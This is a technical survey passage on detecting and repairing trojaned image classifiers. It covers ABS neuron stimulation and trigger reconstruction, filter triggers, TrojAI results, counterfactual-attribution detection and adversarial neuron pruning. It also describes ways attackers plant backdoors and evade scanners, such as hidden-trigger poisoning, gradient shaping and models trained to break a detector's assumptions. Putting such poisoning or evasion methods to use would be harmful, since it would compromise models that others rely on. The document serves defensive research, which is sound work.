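| A | 4 | 1 | −3 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| C | 4 | 6 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.31 |

For pixel A, the pattern's gradient is 0.5·(−3) = −1.5, so the pattern value rises by 0.15. The mask's gradient is 0.4·(−3) + 0.5 = −0.7, so the mask value rises by 0.07. The patch becomes brighter and more opaque at this point. Pixel B helps slightly, but too little to offset the penalty on mask size, so its mask value falls. Pixel C excites the candidate as strongly as A does, but it excites the neighbours even more, so both its pattern and mask values fall. This is how confounding affects the search. If every pixel that drives the candidate behaves like C, the mask fades away and no trigger emerges.

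Once the mask exceeds the size limit, the penalty adds *w*_large to the gradient of every mask value. With *w*_large = 10, pixel A's mask gradient changes from −0.7 to 9.3, so even the most useful part of the patch fades until the mask total is back under the limit. Gradient steps produce mask values between 0 and 1, although Liu and colleagues describe the values as either 0 or 1. The limit therefore restricts opacity as well as area, and a half-transparent patch over 12 per cent of the picture counts as 6 per cent.

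A search can succeed without reproducing the trigger exactly. Some of the reconstructed patches in the ABS paper closely resembled the attacker's trigger but appeared elsewhere in the picture. Liu and colleagues found that those trojans worked in any position, so the random starting values determined where the patch ended up. The search can also miss a trigger if the gradients do not lead towards it. Reese and colleagues describe GRASP (gradient shaping), an attack that evades gradient-based searches by altering how fast the model's output changes around triggered pictures.

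### From a patch to a verdict

ABS runs this search for each of its ten candidates, using 30 per cent of the supplied pictures. It then stamps the finished patch on the remaining pictures and records the share that the model assigns to the target label. Liu and colleagues call this share the attack success rate of the reverse-engineered trojan trigger, or REASR. Generating the triggers took 80 seconds to about 18 minutes per model, depending on the network.

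REASR depends only on the model's final output. A patch scores badly if it cannot raise the candidate neuron's activation, or if it does but neighbouring neurons cancel the effect. Testing on held-back pictures matters because a patch has many adjustable values. On a 32 by 32 picture, a patch covering 6 per cent has about 61 pixels and 183 colour values, which may be enough to change the classification of a few particular pictures without working on others.

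The test is coarse when there are few pictures. With one picture for each of ten labels, ABS builds the patch from three and tests it on seven, so a single picture changes REASR by 14 percentage points. The paper also reports a REASR of 80 per cent for a clean model, which seven pictures cannot produce, so Liu and colleagues evidently used a different number in some tests. In the fourth TrojAI round, the organisers cut the number of clean pictures from 10–20 to 2–5. ABS had a higher false-alarm rate in that round than in the other two that Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) examined in *EX-RAY*. They explain that with so few pictures, a scanner can easily find a meaningless patch that flips all of them.

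How high REASR must be to indicate a trojan depends on the model. When Qiu and colleagues ran the released code on clean models, the highest REASR was about 9 per cent for one network trained on traffic signs and 58 per cent for another trained on CIFAR-10. The ABS paper therefore reconstructs patches from 100 randomly chosen neurons in the same model and calls the model trojaned if a candidate's REASR is an outlier among theirs. A REASR of 60 per cent would be weak evidence of a trojan if random neurons often reached 55 per cent.

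This comparison requires ten times as many reconstructions as the candidates alone. Liu and colleagues do not define an outlier, and they report raw REASR values because the final verdict would depend on such settings. According to Qiu and colleagues, the released code uses a simpler rule and flags any model with a REASR above 88 per cent. According to Liu's instructions, the program saves images of triggers that exceed 80 per cent. The verdict on a model could therefore depend on which rule is used.

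### Loss weights and the size limit

Liu and colleagues tested how much the result depends on the weights in the loss function, using trojaned models with the ten-layer Network in Network design. They varied *w*₂, the weight on the candidate's activation, from 0.000001 to 0.01, and *w*₃, the weight on mask size, from 0.5 to 5,000. The average REASR was 98 per cent at every setting. However, raising the similarity weight used for filters from 10 to 100 reduced the average from 98 to 25 per cent.

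These results are reassuring about missed trojans, but they don't cover clean models, where REASR must stay low to avoid false alarms. A setting that made every reconstruction succeed would score perfectly in this test, even though it could not tell trojaned models from clean ones. Liu and colleagues also never removed a term altogether, so the test cannot show whether keeping the rest of the layer unchanged makes any difference.

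The printed default weights, 0.0001 for *w*₂ and 50 for *w*₃, are hard to reconcile with the printed formula. One fully covered pixel would add 50 to the loss, while raising the candidate's activation by 100 would reduce it by only 0.01. An empty mask would therefore minimize the loss unless the *f*₂ term makes up the difference. The paper gives no value for *w*₁, and the software probably scales the terms in a way the paper omits, so a programmer would need to check these weights before using them.

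The size limit has a much clearer effect. Liu and colleagues trojaned CIFAR-10 models with triggers covering between 2 and 25 per cent of the picture and ran the reconstruction with different limits. These are some of the resulting REASR values, in per cent:

| Size limit | 2% trigger | 4% trigger | 6% trigger | 10% trigger | 14% trigger | 19% trigger | 25% trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
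| 2% | 100 | 100 | 8 | 23 | 13 | 15 | 25 |
| 6% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 33 | 58 | 40 |
| 14% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 85 | 100 | 75 |
| 25% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

With the 6 per cent limit, which the paper's other experiments used, REASR is 100 per cent for a trigger of 6 per cent and 33 per cent for one of 14 per cent. Reconstruction works reliably only when the limit is at least roughly as large as the trigger, although Liu and colleagues list independence from trigger size among the advantages of ABS. Their claim may be true of stimulation, which doesn't use the trigger. Reconstruction at the 6 per cent limit also recovered triggers of 10 per cent, perhaps because part of a trigger can be enough to set off the trojan, or because a larger, partly transparent patch can fit within the limit. Size isn't the only influence, because at three of these four limits the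 19 per cent trigger was easier to recover than the 14 per cent one.

This table also covers only trojaned models, so it doesn't show whether a defender who doesn't know the trigger's size could safely choose 25 per cent. A generous limit leaves room to paste in real features of the target label, which can make a clean model look trojaned. *EX-RAY* reports this effect in the second TrojAI round, where the polygon triggers covered between 85 and 3,200 pixels. As Liu and colleagues raised the limit from 400 pixels to 3,200, the number of clean models that ABS wrongly flagged grew to more than 400 out of 552. They chose a limit of 900 pixels for their main experiments on that round, well below the size of the largest triggers.

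A limit can also be too strict. The reimplementation in trojanvision has a default maximum trigger size of 16. If the unit is pixels, which the documentation doesn't state, the limit is 1.6 per cent of a CIFAR-10 image. A scan with that setting would usually miss a trigger covering 6 per cent, going by the table.

### The extra term in the TrojAI version

Liu says that the team enhanced its code for the TrojAI competition to improve performance, for example by adding a term to the loss that increases the target label's logit, while still rewarding stimulation of the compromised neuron. In the notation used here, the search subtracts a multiple of *Z*ₜ(*x*′), the logit of target label *t* on the stamped picture, from the loss.

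The new term addresses a weakness in the original loss, which doesn't refer to any label. The original loss raises one neuron's activation and assumes the output will respond as the NSF predicts. This fails if the activation overshoots the peak or if changes in neighbouring neurons cancel the effect. In both cases the target logit falls, and the new term redirects the search to raise it again.

Adding the logit to the loss also makes a successful reconstruction weaker evidence about the neuron. In the original version, a high REASR meant that a search aimed at one neuron had produced a patch that forced the label. With the logit in the loss, the optimiser can find a patch that forces the label but barely affects the candidate neuron. The patch still shows that something small can force a label, which is what the defender mainly wants to know, but it no longer confirms that the candidate is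 compromised. The scan also becomes more like Neural Cleanse, which sometimes produced a wing instead of the trigger when searching for a patch that forced a label.

*EX-RAY* similarly describes ABS as optimising a patch that flips pictures to the target label, and as sampling neurons to work out which labels are worth trying. On this account, stimulation mainly saves time by narrowing the search. The outlier test would then be less informative, because a search that starts from a random neuron could also find the trigger through the logit if it aimed at the right label. Liu reports no comparison with and without the new term, so the neuron's contribution to the competition results is unknown.

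### Whether compromised neurons are less confounded

The main evidence for the claim about confounding comes from comparing neurons within the trojaned models. Liu and colleagues counted each model's candidate neurons as compromised if they led to an effective patch, and compared them with the rest of the model's ten candidates. They measured how much the patches raised the activations in each group relative to their original values. The increase was larger for the compromised group in all 12 combinations of network and dataset, by a factor of 1.6 to 14. In the Network in Network models trained on CIFAR-10, patches raised the activations of compromised neurons by 102 times their original value and those of the other candidates by at most 7.6 times. The highest logit rose from about 10 to 113 in the compromised group and from about 9 to 18 in the other.

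This result fits the claim, but the comparison is partly circular. A candidate counted as compromised only if its REASR was within 5 percentage points of the best in its model, so the groups differ in how well the reconstruction worked, and it is unsurprising that successful patches moved their neurons further. Confounding is also a relation between a neuron and its neighbours, and the measurements leave out the neighbours. A direct test would measure how much the rest of the layer changed for each unit of increase in the candidate's activation, and would include strong neurons from clean models.

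The clearest counterexamples are some clean CIFAR-10 models, for which ABS built patches that resembled antlers and made the models classify most pictures as "deer". Liu and colleagues explain that most deer in the dataset have antlers, so the models rely heavily on them. An antler is small and distinctive, and can appear in front of any background without the rest of the deer. A neuron that responds to antlers can therefore be easy to activate by changing the picture, even though nobody tampered with the model. The outlier test does little to prevent such false positives, because this neuron would also stand out from 100 random ones.

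A clean model from the second TrojAI round shows why this is hard to avoid. Two of its labels were artificial traffic signs, both blue octagons, that differed only in a small symbol at the centre. When ABS searched for a patch to turn one sign into the other, it produced something resembling the second sign's symbol and reported the model as trojaned. Compromised neurons are expected in a trojaned model because it must learn to detect the trigger, which is all that separates the stamped copy of a picture from the original. The clean model had to learn to detect the symbol on these signs for the same reason, which would also produce neurons that a small patch can drive.

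## Triggers that are image filters or other transformations

The search described so far produces a patch, so it cannot find a trigger that is an image filter. Liu and colleagues therefore added a second search to ABS that learns a transformation of the whole image. The stimulation step is the same for both searches.

### Why a mask and a pattern cannot describe a filter

Let *F*(*x*) be the image produced by applying a trigger to image *x*. A fixed perturbation adds the same values to every image, so *F*(*x*) − *x* is constant. An opaque patch changes each image by a different amount because the pixels underneath differ, but the covered pixels always end up with the same colours. With a feature-space trigger, such as an image filter, *F*(*x*) − *x* also varies between images, but no single mask and pattern can account for the changes.

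A filter that raises contrast is a simple case. Suppose it replaces each pixel value *x* with 1.5·*x* − 0.25, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness). If a pixel has the value 0.6 in one picture and 0.4 in another, the filter turns these into 0.65 and 0.35. To do the same, the stamping formula would have to satisfy

0.65 = (1 − *m*)·0.6 + *m*·Δ

0.35 = (1 − *m*)·0.4 + *m*·Δ.

Subtracting the second line from the first gives 0.3 = (1 − *m*)·0.2, so *m* = −0.5. But a mask value must lie between 0 and 1. Stamping can shrink or preserve the difference between two pictures, but it cannot enlarge that difference.

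Stamping also treats each colour separately, so it cannot turn a picture black and white, which requires the new red value to depend on the old green and blue ones. It can imitate a tint, for example by applying a yellow pattern with a mask of 0.3 everywhere. However, that mask adds up to 30 per cent of the picture, five times the limit in most of the ABS experiments.

Partial imitations like this may be why patch searches partly work on filters. *UNICORN* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2023) ran Neural Cleanse and three similar searches on CIFAR-10 models trojaned with three Instagram filters. The reconstructed triggers flipped the classification of 64 to 74 per cent of pictures, compared with 87 to 95 per cent when the real trigger was a fixed pattern of pixels.

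Stimulation avoids the problem because it never changes a pixel. If training on filtered pictures produces a neuron that forces the target label, that neuron's NSF has the same kind of peak as it would for a patch. The shortcut of treating a feature map as one neuron may even work well for filters, since a filter alters the whole picture and probably raises a map's activations in many positions at once. But the filter probably also shifts many other maps, which stimulation holds at their unfiltered values. The new difficulty is in reconstructing the trigger, which requires finding a change to the picture that excites the candidate neuron.

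### A matrix in place of a patch

ABS computes three extra versions of the picture. For each pixel and colour, it takes the maximum, the minimum and the average over a small window around that pixel. It stacks these on top of the original picture and multiplies the stack by a learned matrix *T*:

*x*′ = [*x*, max(*x*), min(*x*), avg(*x*)] · *T*.

Liu and colleagues include the extra versions because many image transformations rely on such statistics. A colour picture has three values per pixel, so the stack has twelve, and *T* has to turn them back into three. In *EX-RAY*, Liu and colleagues call the result a "one-layer kernel", which suggests that the same matrix applies at every position. If so, the matrix has only 36 entries, far fewer than the colour values in a typical patch, but each entry affects the entire picture.

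The search then runs as it does for patches, with *T* taking the place of the pattern. Let *s*ᵢ(*p*) be the *i*-th of the twelve stacked values at position *p*, and let *g*꜀(*p*) be the rate at which the cost changes with output colour *c* at that position. One step of gradient descent is

*T*ᵢ꜀ ← *T*ᵢ꜀ − *r* · (the sum over all positions *p* of *s*ᵢ(*p*)·*g*꜀(*p*)).

Each entry therefore moves in the direction that helps on balance across the whole image. If a change excites the candidate neuron in one corner and suppresses it elsewhere, the effects mostly cancel out.

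The contrast filter shows what the extra versions are for. Let *T* give the original pixel a weight of 1.5 and the local average a weight of −0.5. Where the local average is 0.5, this produces

1.5·0.6 − 0.5·0.5 = 0.65

1.5·0.4 − 0.5·0.5 = 0.35,

the same values as before. The gap between the two pixels has grown from 0.2 to 0.3. Where the local average is 0.7, a pixel of 0.6 becomes 0.55, so the same brightness can go up in one place and down in another.

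### What one layer can express

Because *T* mixes colours, it can make a picture black and white. If each output colour takes a third of the red, green and blue inputs, an orange pixel of (0.9, 0.6, 0.3) becomes a grey one of (0.6, 0.6, 0.6). Raising the weights for the blue output by a tenth gives (0.6, 0.6, 0.66), a bluish grey that resembles the Gotham filter. Lowering the weights for blue in a colour picture makes it yellowish, as the Nashville filter does. *T* can also blur a picture by using only the local average, or spread its bright areas by using the local maximum.

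The printed formula has no constant term, so black areas stay black with any matrix. It therefore can't represent filters that fade black to grey or, strictly speaking, 1.5·*x* − 0.25. That filter changes a flat area's brightness from 0.8 to 0.95, whereas the matrix in the example leaves it at 1.5·0.8 − 0.5·0.8 = 0.8. The matrix sharpens local detail instead of stretching the picture's whole range of brightness. Liu and colleagues say that Nashville and Gotham are both one-layer transformations, but this can only be roughly true for filters that raise overall contrast.

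A scan may only need to find a rough match for the attacker's trigger. Wang and colleagues observe in *UNICORN* that a similar trigger can also set off the trojan, and that an exact match matters less for models trojaned with filters and other transformations than for models trojaned with fixed pixel patterns.

Other transformations are much further out of reach:

- A filter that darkens only the corners needs different weights in different places.
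- WaNet, an attack that bends the picture slightly as if it were printed on rubber, moves content from one place to another. A matrix that sees only a small window cannot follow it if the movement is larger than the window.
- BppAttack reduces the number of colour levels, which requires sudden steps in brightness.
- The input-aware attack trains a neural network to draw a different trigger for each picture.
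- DFST, a deep feature-space attack, restyles the whole picture with a generative network.

Liu and colleagues restrict their claims to one-layer transformations and warn that triggers from complex generative models may defeat ABS. ABS could fail on these triggers even if stimulation found the right neuron, because the second stage could not confirm it.

### Keeping the picture recognisable

A patch search has a size limit, but a filter covers everything, so ABS needs another way to stop the matrix from destroying the picture. It uses the structural similarity index (SSIM), a standard measure of how alike two pictures look, which ranges from −1 to 1. Within a small window, let μ and μ′ be the mean brightness before and after the change, σ² and σ′² the variances, and *c* the covariance between the two versions. Leaving out two small constants that prevent division by zero,

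SSIM = [2·μ·μ′ / (μ² + μ′²)] · [2·*c* / (σ² + σ′²)].

The contrast filter keeps the mean at 0.5, so the first factor is 1. The filter multiplies every deviation from the mean by 1.5, so *c* = 1.5·σ² and σ′² = 2.25·σ². The second factor is therefore 3/3.25, or about 0.92. By this measure the change is mild, even though it is easy to see.

ABS subtracts *w*₄·SSIM(*x*, *x*′) from the loss it minimises, which rewards matrices that keep the picture similar. At the default weight of 10, this term makes the loss 0.8 higher for the contrast filter than for an unchanged picture. At a weight of 100 the difference is 8, and the optimiser may reach a lower loss by hardly changing the picture. This probably explains why the average REASR fell from 98 to 25 per cent in the sensitivity test. At a weight of 1,000 it fell further, to 10 per cent, so the default is the highest tested weight that works.

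A low weight can let the matrix recolour pictures so heavily that even a clean model misclassifies them. Without clean models, the sensitivity test gives no lower limit for the weight. The version of ABS in *EX-RAY* also bounds the SSIM score to keep the matrix from changing the picture too much.

### Nashville and Gotham

In the ABS paper, Liu and colleagues trained 44 models with one of the two filters as the trigger. For each of seven combinations of network and small-picture dataset, they trained three models per filter, one each with 1, 9 and 50 per cent of the training data poisoned. They trained the other two on ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs and 1,000 labels. Most of the 44 models kept their ordinary accuracy, but one type of traffic-sign network lost more than 4 percentage points with either filter.

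REASR was between 90 and 100 per cent for both filters in every combination, about the same as for patches. Neural Cleanse detected only 17 to 33 per cent of the small-picture models, even with the full training set. The paper prints these figures next to 97 to 100 per cent for ABS, but the ABS figures are average REASR values and the Neural Cleanse figures are shares of models detected, so the comparison is uneven.

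The results for clean models are harder to interpret. For two of the four networks, the highest REASR among clean CIFAR-10 models was 80 per cent, only 10 points below the weakest filter results. Liu and colleagues don't say how often the filter search produced high scores on clean models. A defender would want to know this because a filter's matrix can alter every pixel, while a patch can cover at most 6 per cent of them.

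ABS did less well in a later comparison. In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) trained 20 clean CIFAR-10 models and 20 trojaned ones with the Nashville filter as the trigger. They ran ABS on all 40 with its default settings and ten clean pictures per label. ABS flagged 13 of the trojaned models and none of the clean ones. K-Arm, a scanner by Shen and colleagues that searches for patches, detected none of the trojaned models.

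ABS did worse on triggers that its matrix cannot represent, catching 11 of 20 WaNet models and 3 of 20 models with input-aware triggers. Wang and colleagues were promoting a rival method, FeatureRE, but one of them, Shiqing Ma, had also worked on ABS. The missed Nashville models matter most, because Nashville was one of the two filters that ABS was designed to handle.

### Filters in the TrojAI rounds

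The TrojAI test team called its filters "instagram-triggers". Reese and colleagues single them out because many trigger searches rely on the trigger being compact, whereas these filters change colour across the whole picture. *EX-RAY* gives the results of plain ABS on the public models from three rounds. The last two columns, calculated from those results, compare ABS with a scanner that labels every model clean.

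| Round | Filter-trojaned models flagged | Clean models flagged | Correct verdicts, ABS | Correct verdicts, all called clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 260 of 276 | 293 of 552 | 63% | 67% |
| 3 | 213 of 252 | 334 of 504 | 51% | 67% |
| 4 | 331 of 361 | 376 of 504 | 53% | 58% |

ABS caught between 85 and 94 per cent of the trojaned models, but it also flagged between 53 and 75 per cent of the clean ones. Calling every model clean would have been more accurate in each round. A careful user would get better results from ABS, because Liu and colleagues deliberately chose settings that would miss few trojaned models. They needed many false alarms to test EX-RAY, an add-on that removes them. Still, the search for filters flagged more clean models than the search for polygons did in all three rounds.

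The TrojAI setting makes such errors likely. Many of its triggers work on only one victim label, so the scanner has to accept a filter that turns one label into another. A model with 25 labels has 600 ordered pairs of labels, and one easily confused pair is enough to cause a false alarm. Some of the artificial traffic signs differed mainly in colour. *EX-RAY* shows two whose clearest difference was that one had a red border and the other a white one. A matrix that copies the red value into all three output colours turns pure red, (1, 0, 0), into white, (1, 1, 1), and leaves white unchanged. If a clean model relies on the border to separate those signs, this matrix will change its prediction from the red-bordered sign to the white-bordered one, which is the correct response to the altered image.

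In round 3, the organisers tried to make labels harder to confuse by adding adversarial training, which trains a model on pictures altered to fool it. But the share of clean models flagged in the filter search rose from 53 to 66 per cent. Adversarial training usually protects against small changes to individual pixels, whereas a filter makes a large, uniform change, which may be why the training did not help here. In round 4, when the scanner had fewer clean pictures, the share rose further, to 75 per cent.

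### Large triggers made of natural content

Some attackers use ordinary objects as triggers. In *EX-RAY*, Liu and colleagues tested ABS on three such attacks, using its patch search with a higher size limit.

In a composite attack, the trigger is two familiar things appearing together. The attacker mixes pictures from two labels and gives the mixtures a third label. In one CIFAR-10 example, a car combined with an airplane makes the model output "bird". The trojan responds to the combination of features rather than to a fixed patch of pixels, so different photographs of the same two things can set it off. A face recogniser with a composite trojan responded to new photographs of the two people used in its trigger.

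In a reflection attack, the attacker lays a faint reflection of a second picture, such as a triangular road sign, over the training pictures to imitate photographs taken through glass. The trigger can cover the whole picture, and its shapes look like something a camera might have recorded.

A hidden-trigger attack uses an ordinary patch to trigger the trojan, but the patch never appears in the training data. The attacker slightly alters pictures with the target label until their activations inside the network resemble those of victim pictures stamped with the patch. The labels remain correct, so a person checking the data sees nothing wrong. During training, the model learns to associate the patch's features with the target label. This indirect method is harder and needs a larger patch. On ImageNet, a high attack success rate required a patch of 60 by 60 pixels, about 7 per cent of a standard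 224 by 224 picture.

| Attack | Dataset | Size limit | Share of picture | Trojaned models flagged | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite | CIFAR-10 | 600 pixels | 59% | 5 of 5 | 20 of 20 |
| Reflection | CIFAR-10 | 256 pixels | 25% | 5 of 5 | 17 of 20 |
| Hidden trigger | ImageNet | 4,000 pixels | 8% | 6 of 6 | 16 of 17 |

ABS flagged every trojaned model, but it also flagged 53 of the 57 clean ones, so its results did little to distinguish the two. In the composite test, it flagged every model. The clean CIFAR-10 models came from the original ABS experiments, where none had a REASR above 80 per cent under the 6 per cent limit. The larger limit caused the false alarms, because a patch that covers 59 per cent of a picture can contain most of an object, such as a dog.

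The patches contained more information than the verdicts. For the composite trojan with the target label "bird", ABS produced a patch with car features such as wheels. For a reflection trojan with the target "airplane", the patch contained parts of the triangular sign. On clean models, it produced dog features for "dog", antlers for "deer" and something like a pair of trousers for "jeans". A person looking at the patches could often guess which models were trojaned, because their patches showed features unrelated to the target label. REASR does not capture this difference, since it measures only how many pictures a patch flips.

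### A group of features instead of one neuron

FeatureRE and UNICORN replace the matrix with neural networks that can learn more complicated transformations. They also replace the single compromised neuron with a small group of activations in a late layer, limited by default to 5 per cent of the layer in FeatureRE and 10 per cent in UNICORN. Both assume that once this group takes certain values, the model outputs the target label whatever the other activations are. When Wang and colleagues removed this assumption from UNICORN, the average success rate of its reconstructed triggers on one network fell from 94 to 65 per cent. FeatureRE detected 18 of the 20 Nashville models, with one false alarm, but an attacker can train a model to violate the assumption. When Wang and colleagues tested this, FeatureRE's detection accuracy fell from 98 to 65 per cent, though the trojaned models also lost about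 7 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary pictures.

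## Other methods that excite or perturb neurons

FeatureRE and UNICORN, like ABS, use a reconstructed trigger to decide whether a model is trojaned. Other detectors excite or perturb neurons and measure how the model's outputs change. Some of these don't search for a trigger at all, so they don't require an assumption about whether it is a patch or a filter.

### Exciting neurons that favour another label

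*Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions*, by Karan Sikka and colleagues at SRI International, describes a detector that works on the penultimate layer, the last before the logits. It starts by calculating attributions, which estimate how much each neuron contributes to a label's logit. Researchers normally use attributions to explain the label a model predicted, but the SRI detector calculates them for every label the model did not predict, which is why Sikka and colleagues call them counterfactual.

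One of the two formulas they tried multiplies a neuron's activation by the gradient of the logit. If only one linear layer separates the neuron from the logits, the gradient is just a weight, so

attribution of neuron *n* to label *k* = *w*(*n*,*k*)·*a*ₙ.

A neuron with an activation of 0.5 on a picture of a car and a weight of 3 to "airplane" has an attribution of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 to "airplane". The detector averages these values over the clean pictures and ranks the neurons separately for each label. Sikka and colleagues call the neurons that encode a trigger ghost neurons, and expect them to rank near the top for the target label even though no picture contains the trigger.

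The detector then excites the neurons in order of rank, a few more at each step, by setting them to twice the highest activation found anywhere in the layer. After each step it measures the model's accuracy on the clean pictures. Suppose the highest activation is 4 and the neurons start near zero, so exciting a neuron raises its activation by about 8. Suppose also that the target label's logit is 18 below the correct label's on a typical picture. In a trojaned model where the top neuron has a weight of 3 to the target label, exciting that neuron alone adds about 24 to the target's logit and changes the answer. In a clean model where no weight is above 0.5, each neuron adds at most about 4, so changing the answer takes at least five neurons. Accuracy therefore drops immediately in the trojaned model and more slowly in the clean one.

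ABS would have trouble in this layer because only a linear layer sits above it, so each neuron's NSF is a straight line with no peak. The SRI detector doesn't need a peak because it measures how many neurons must be excited, at a fixed level, to change the model's answers. It also excites the neurons together, so the trojan doesn't have to depend on a single neuron.

The result is one accuracy curve per label. Sikka and colleagues say that picking the label with the steepest fall doesn't carry over between models with different designs and numbers of labels, so they train a second network on the curves. This network summarises each curve as a list of numbers, keeps the largest value at each position across all the lists, and uses those values to classify the model as clean or trojaned. Because it keeps only the largest values, the order of the labels makes no difference and their number can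 vary.

Training this network requires models already known to be clean or trojaned. Sikka and colleagues used four collections of models, with half the models trojaned. One collection contained models that read handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), and the others came from the first three TrojAI rounds. For each of five random splits of a collection, they trained on 80 per cent of the models and tested on 10 per cent. The table gives the average ROC-AUC for one version of the detector and three earlier methods. Among the earlier methods, Cassandra measures how a model responds to adversarial patterns that work on many pictures, and ULP feeds the model a set of learned noise patterns.

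| Collection | Models | SRI detector | Cassandra | Neural Cleanse | ULP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 810 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| TrojAI round 1 | 1,000 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| TrojAI round 2 | 1,104 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.63 | – |
| TrojAI round 3 | 1,008 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.61 | – |

The paper's abstract claims consistent gains of more than 10 per cent over earlier methods, but only the round 2 results support this, with a lead of 0.12 over the best competing method. In the other collections, the SRI detector and Cassandra score within 0.02 of each other.

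Round 2 introduced filters and triggers that work on only some labels, and both lowered the SRI detector's performance. On subsets of that round, its ROC-AUC was 0.83 for polygon triggers and 0.65 for filters. The ROC-AUC was 0.95 when the trigger worked on every label, 0.63 when it worked on two victim labels, and 0.55, little better than guessing, when it worked on one. The detector had trouble with filters even though it never searches for a patch. Sikka and colleagues suggest that a trigger spread across the whole picture makes the ghost neurons harder to find.

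The detector outputs a probability but no trigger to support it. A defender with one downloaded model also lacks a collection of models to train the detector on. She would have to train hundreds herself or use a public set and hope that her model resembles those in it. Reese and colleagues list a later SRI method that looks for anomalies in attention and attribution patterns, and another that learns directly from weights.

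### Driving activations up from random noise

*Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes a detector that needs no real pictures. If a trigger works whatever else the picture shows, it should also work on random noise. The detector therefore starts from noise images, or from real pictures if any are available, and looks for a pattern that strongly excites the penultimate layer.

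It stamps a pattern Δ through a mask *m*, using the same formula as Neural Cleanse, and adjusts both to maximise

*u*₁·*a*₁(*x*′) + *u*₂·*a*₂(*x*′) + … + *u*_d·*a*_d(*x*′) − λ·sum(*m*).

Here *a*₁ to *a*_d are the activations of the layer's *d* neurons on the stamped image *x*′, and λ sets the penalty on the mask's size. The weights *u*₁ to *u*_d determine how much each neuron counts. They are nonnegative and sum to 1, and the search adjusts them along with the image, so nobody has to pick neurons in advance.

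Suppose a layer has three neurons with activations of 4, 1 and 1, and each starts with a *u* of 0.33. A step of size 0.1 adds a tenth of each activation, giving 0.73, 0.43 and 0.43. The method then subtracts 0.2 from each to bring the total back to 1, leaving 0.53, 0.23 and 0.23. If the activations stayed the same, three more steps would give the first neuron all the weight. The search therefore tends towards a single neuron, as in ABS, but it can switch to a different neuron along the way. ABS fixes its ten candidates before it reconstructs any triggers, so it missed the compromised neuron that ranked 134th.

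For the verdict, the detector compares the logits before and after stamping. For each label *k* it calculates

*L*ₖ = the average, over all starting images, of *Z*ₖ(*x*′) − *Z*ₖ(*x*),

and reports a trojan if any *L*ₖ is above a threshold. This is a rise in a logit, like elevation, but an actual image produces it. Confounding cannot fake the result, because the neighbouring neurons have already had their effect. The search also rewards activation without reference to any label, so a large rise in one label's logit is a real finding and not something the optimiser was told to produce.

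Wang and colleagues tested the detector on ten trojaned and ten clean models with 1,000 starting images. The ROC-AUC was at least 0.99 with both noise and real pictures. On trojaned models the patterns often had the shape of the trigger in a different colour or position, while on clean models they looked like noise. The ROC-AUC was 0.92 in a further test on 40 models, half of them trojaned by an attack that leaves the training labels correct.

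Ten trojaned and ten clean models make only 100 pairs, so an ROC-AUC of 0.99 means that one pair was misranked, and ten clean models are too few to detect a false-alarm rate of a few per cent. ABS produced antlers from some clean CIFAR-10 models, and a search that rewards high activation could do the same. With the stamping formula, the search also can't reconstruct most filters faithfully.

The method detects trojans less accurately when the attacker's trigger works less often. Wang and colleagues poisoned less of the training data to make trojaned models with lower attack success rates. The ROC-AUC was 0.91 at a success rate of 65 per cent but fell to 0.70 at 30 per cent. A companion method that uses a few clean pictures per label scored 0.82 on those weakest trojans.

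### Disturbing all the neurons at once

Both ABS and the SRI detector examine neurons individually before deciding which to trust. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, instead use an optimiser to find the combination of small perturbations to all neurons that does the most damage. Their method (ANP) repairs trojaned models rather than detecting them, but a later detector uses the observation behind it.

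Let *s* be the weighted sum of a neuron's inputs. ANP changes the neuron's activation to

relu((1 + δ)·*s* + (1 + ξ)·bias),

where δ and ξ are small numbers between −ε and ε, chosen separately for each neuron. The optimiser looks for the values that maximise the model's loss on clean pictures, a number that grows as the model gives the correct labels less probability:

max over δ, ξ of Loss((1 + δ)·weights, (1 + ξ)·biases).

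Small changes can switch on a silent neuron. If *s* is 2 and the bias is −3, the total is −1 and the activation is zero. With ε = 0.4, the optimiser can raise *s* to 2.8 and shrink the bias to −1.8, and the activation becomes 1. Wu and Wang suggest that this happens in trojaned models, where the neurons that respond to the trigger are nearly silent on clean pictures. The noise is more limited than ABS, which can set an activation to any value. If *s* and the bias are both negative, for instance, no allowed δ and ξ will switch the neuron on unless noise in earlier layers changes *s*.

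Wu and Wang compared a clean CIFAR-10 model with two trojaned ones. At the same ε, the trojaned models made more mistakes, and most of those mistakes were predictions of the target label, even though no picture contained a trigger. They also tested whether unbalanced training data could have biased the models towards the target label, since poisoning had left it with 7,250 training pictures and every other label with 4,750. A clean model trained on equally unbalanced data had about the same error rate under noise as an ordinary clean model.

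This account of silent neurons is in tension with the SRI method. An attribution that multiplies activation by gradient is zero for a completely silent neuron, however strongly it affects the target label, so the method of Sikka and colleagues requires ghost neurons to be partly active on clean pictures. They show attributions from a trojaned model whose ghost neurons are partly active. Wu and Wang rely on earlier work on pruning for their claim that the neurons are silent. Both accounts could be right if the activations are small but not zero, and how active the neurons are may differ between attacks.

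To repair a model, ANP gives each neuron a value *q* between 0 and 1 that scales its incoming weights, and solves

min over *q* of [ α·Loss(*q*·weights, biases) + (1 − α)·max over δ, ξ of Loss((*q* + δ)·weights, (1 + ξ)·biases) ].

The first term keeps the model accurate, and the second makes it hard to disturb. Each round starts from random noise, takes one step that increases the loss, and adjusts *q* to reduce the combined loss. After 2,000 rounds, ANP removes the neurons whose *q* is below 0.2. ResNet-18, the network used here, has 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons by Wu and Wang's count, so a few hundred pictures are enough to fit *q*.

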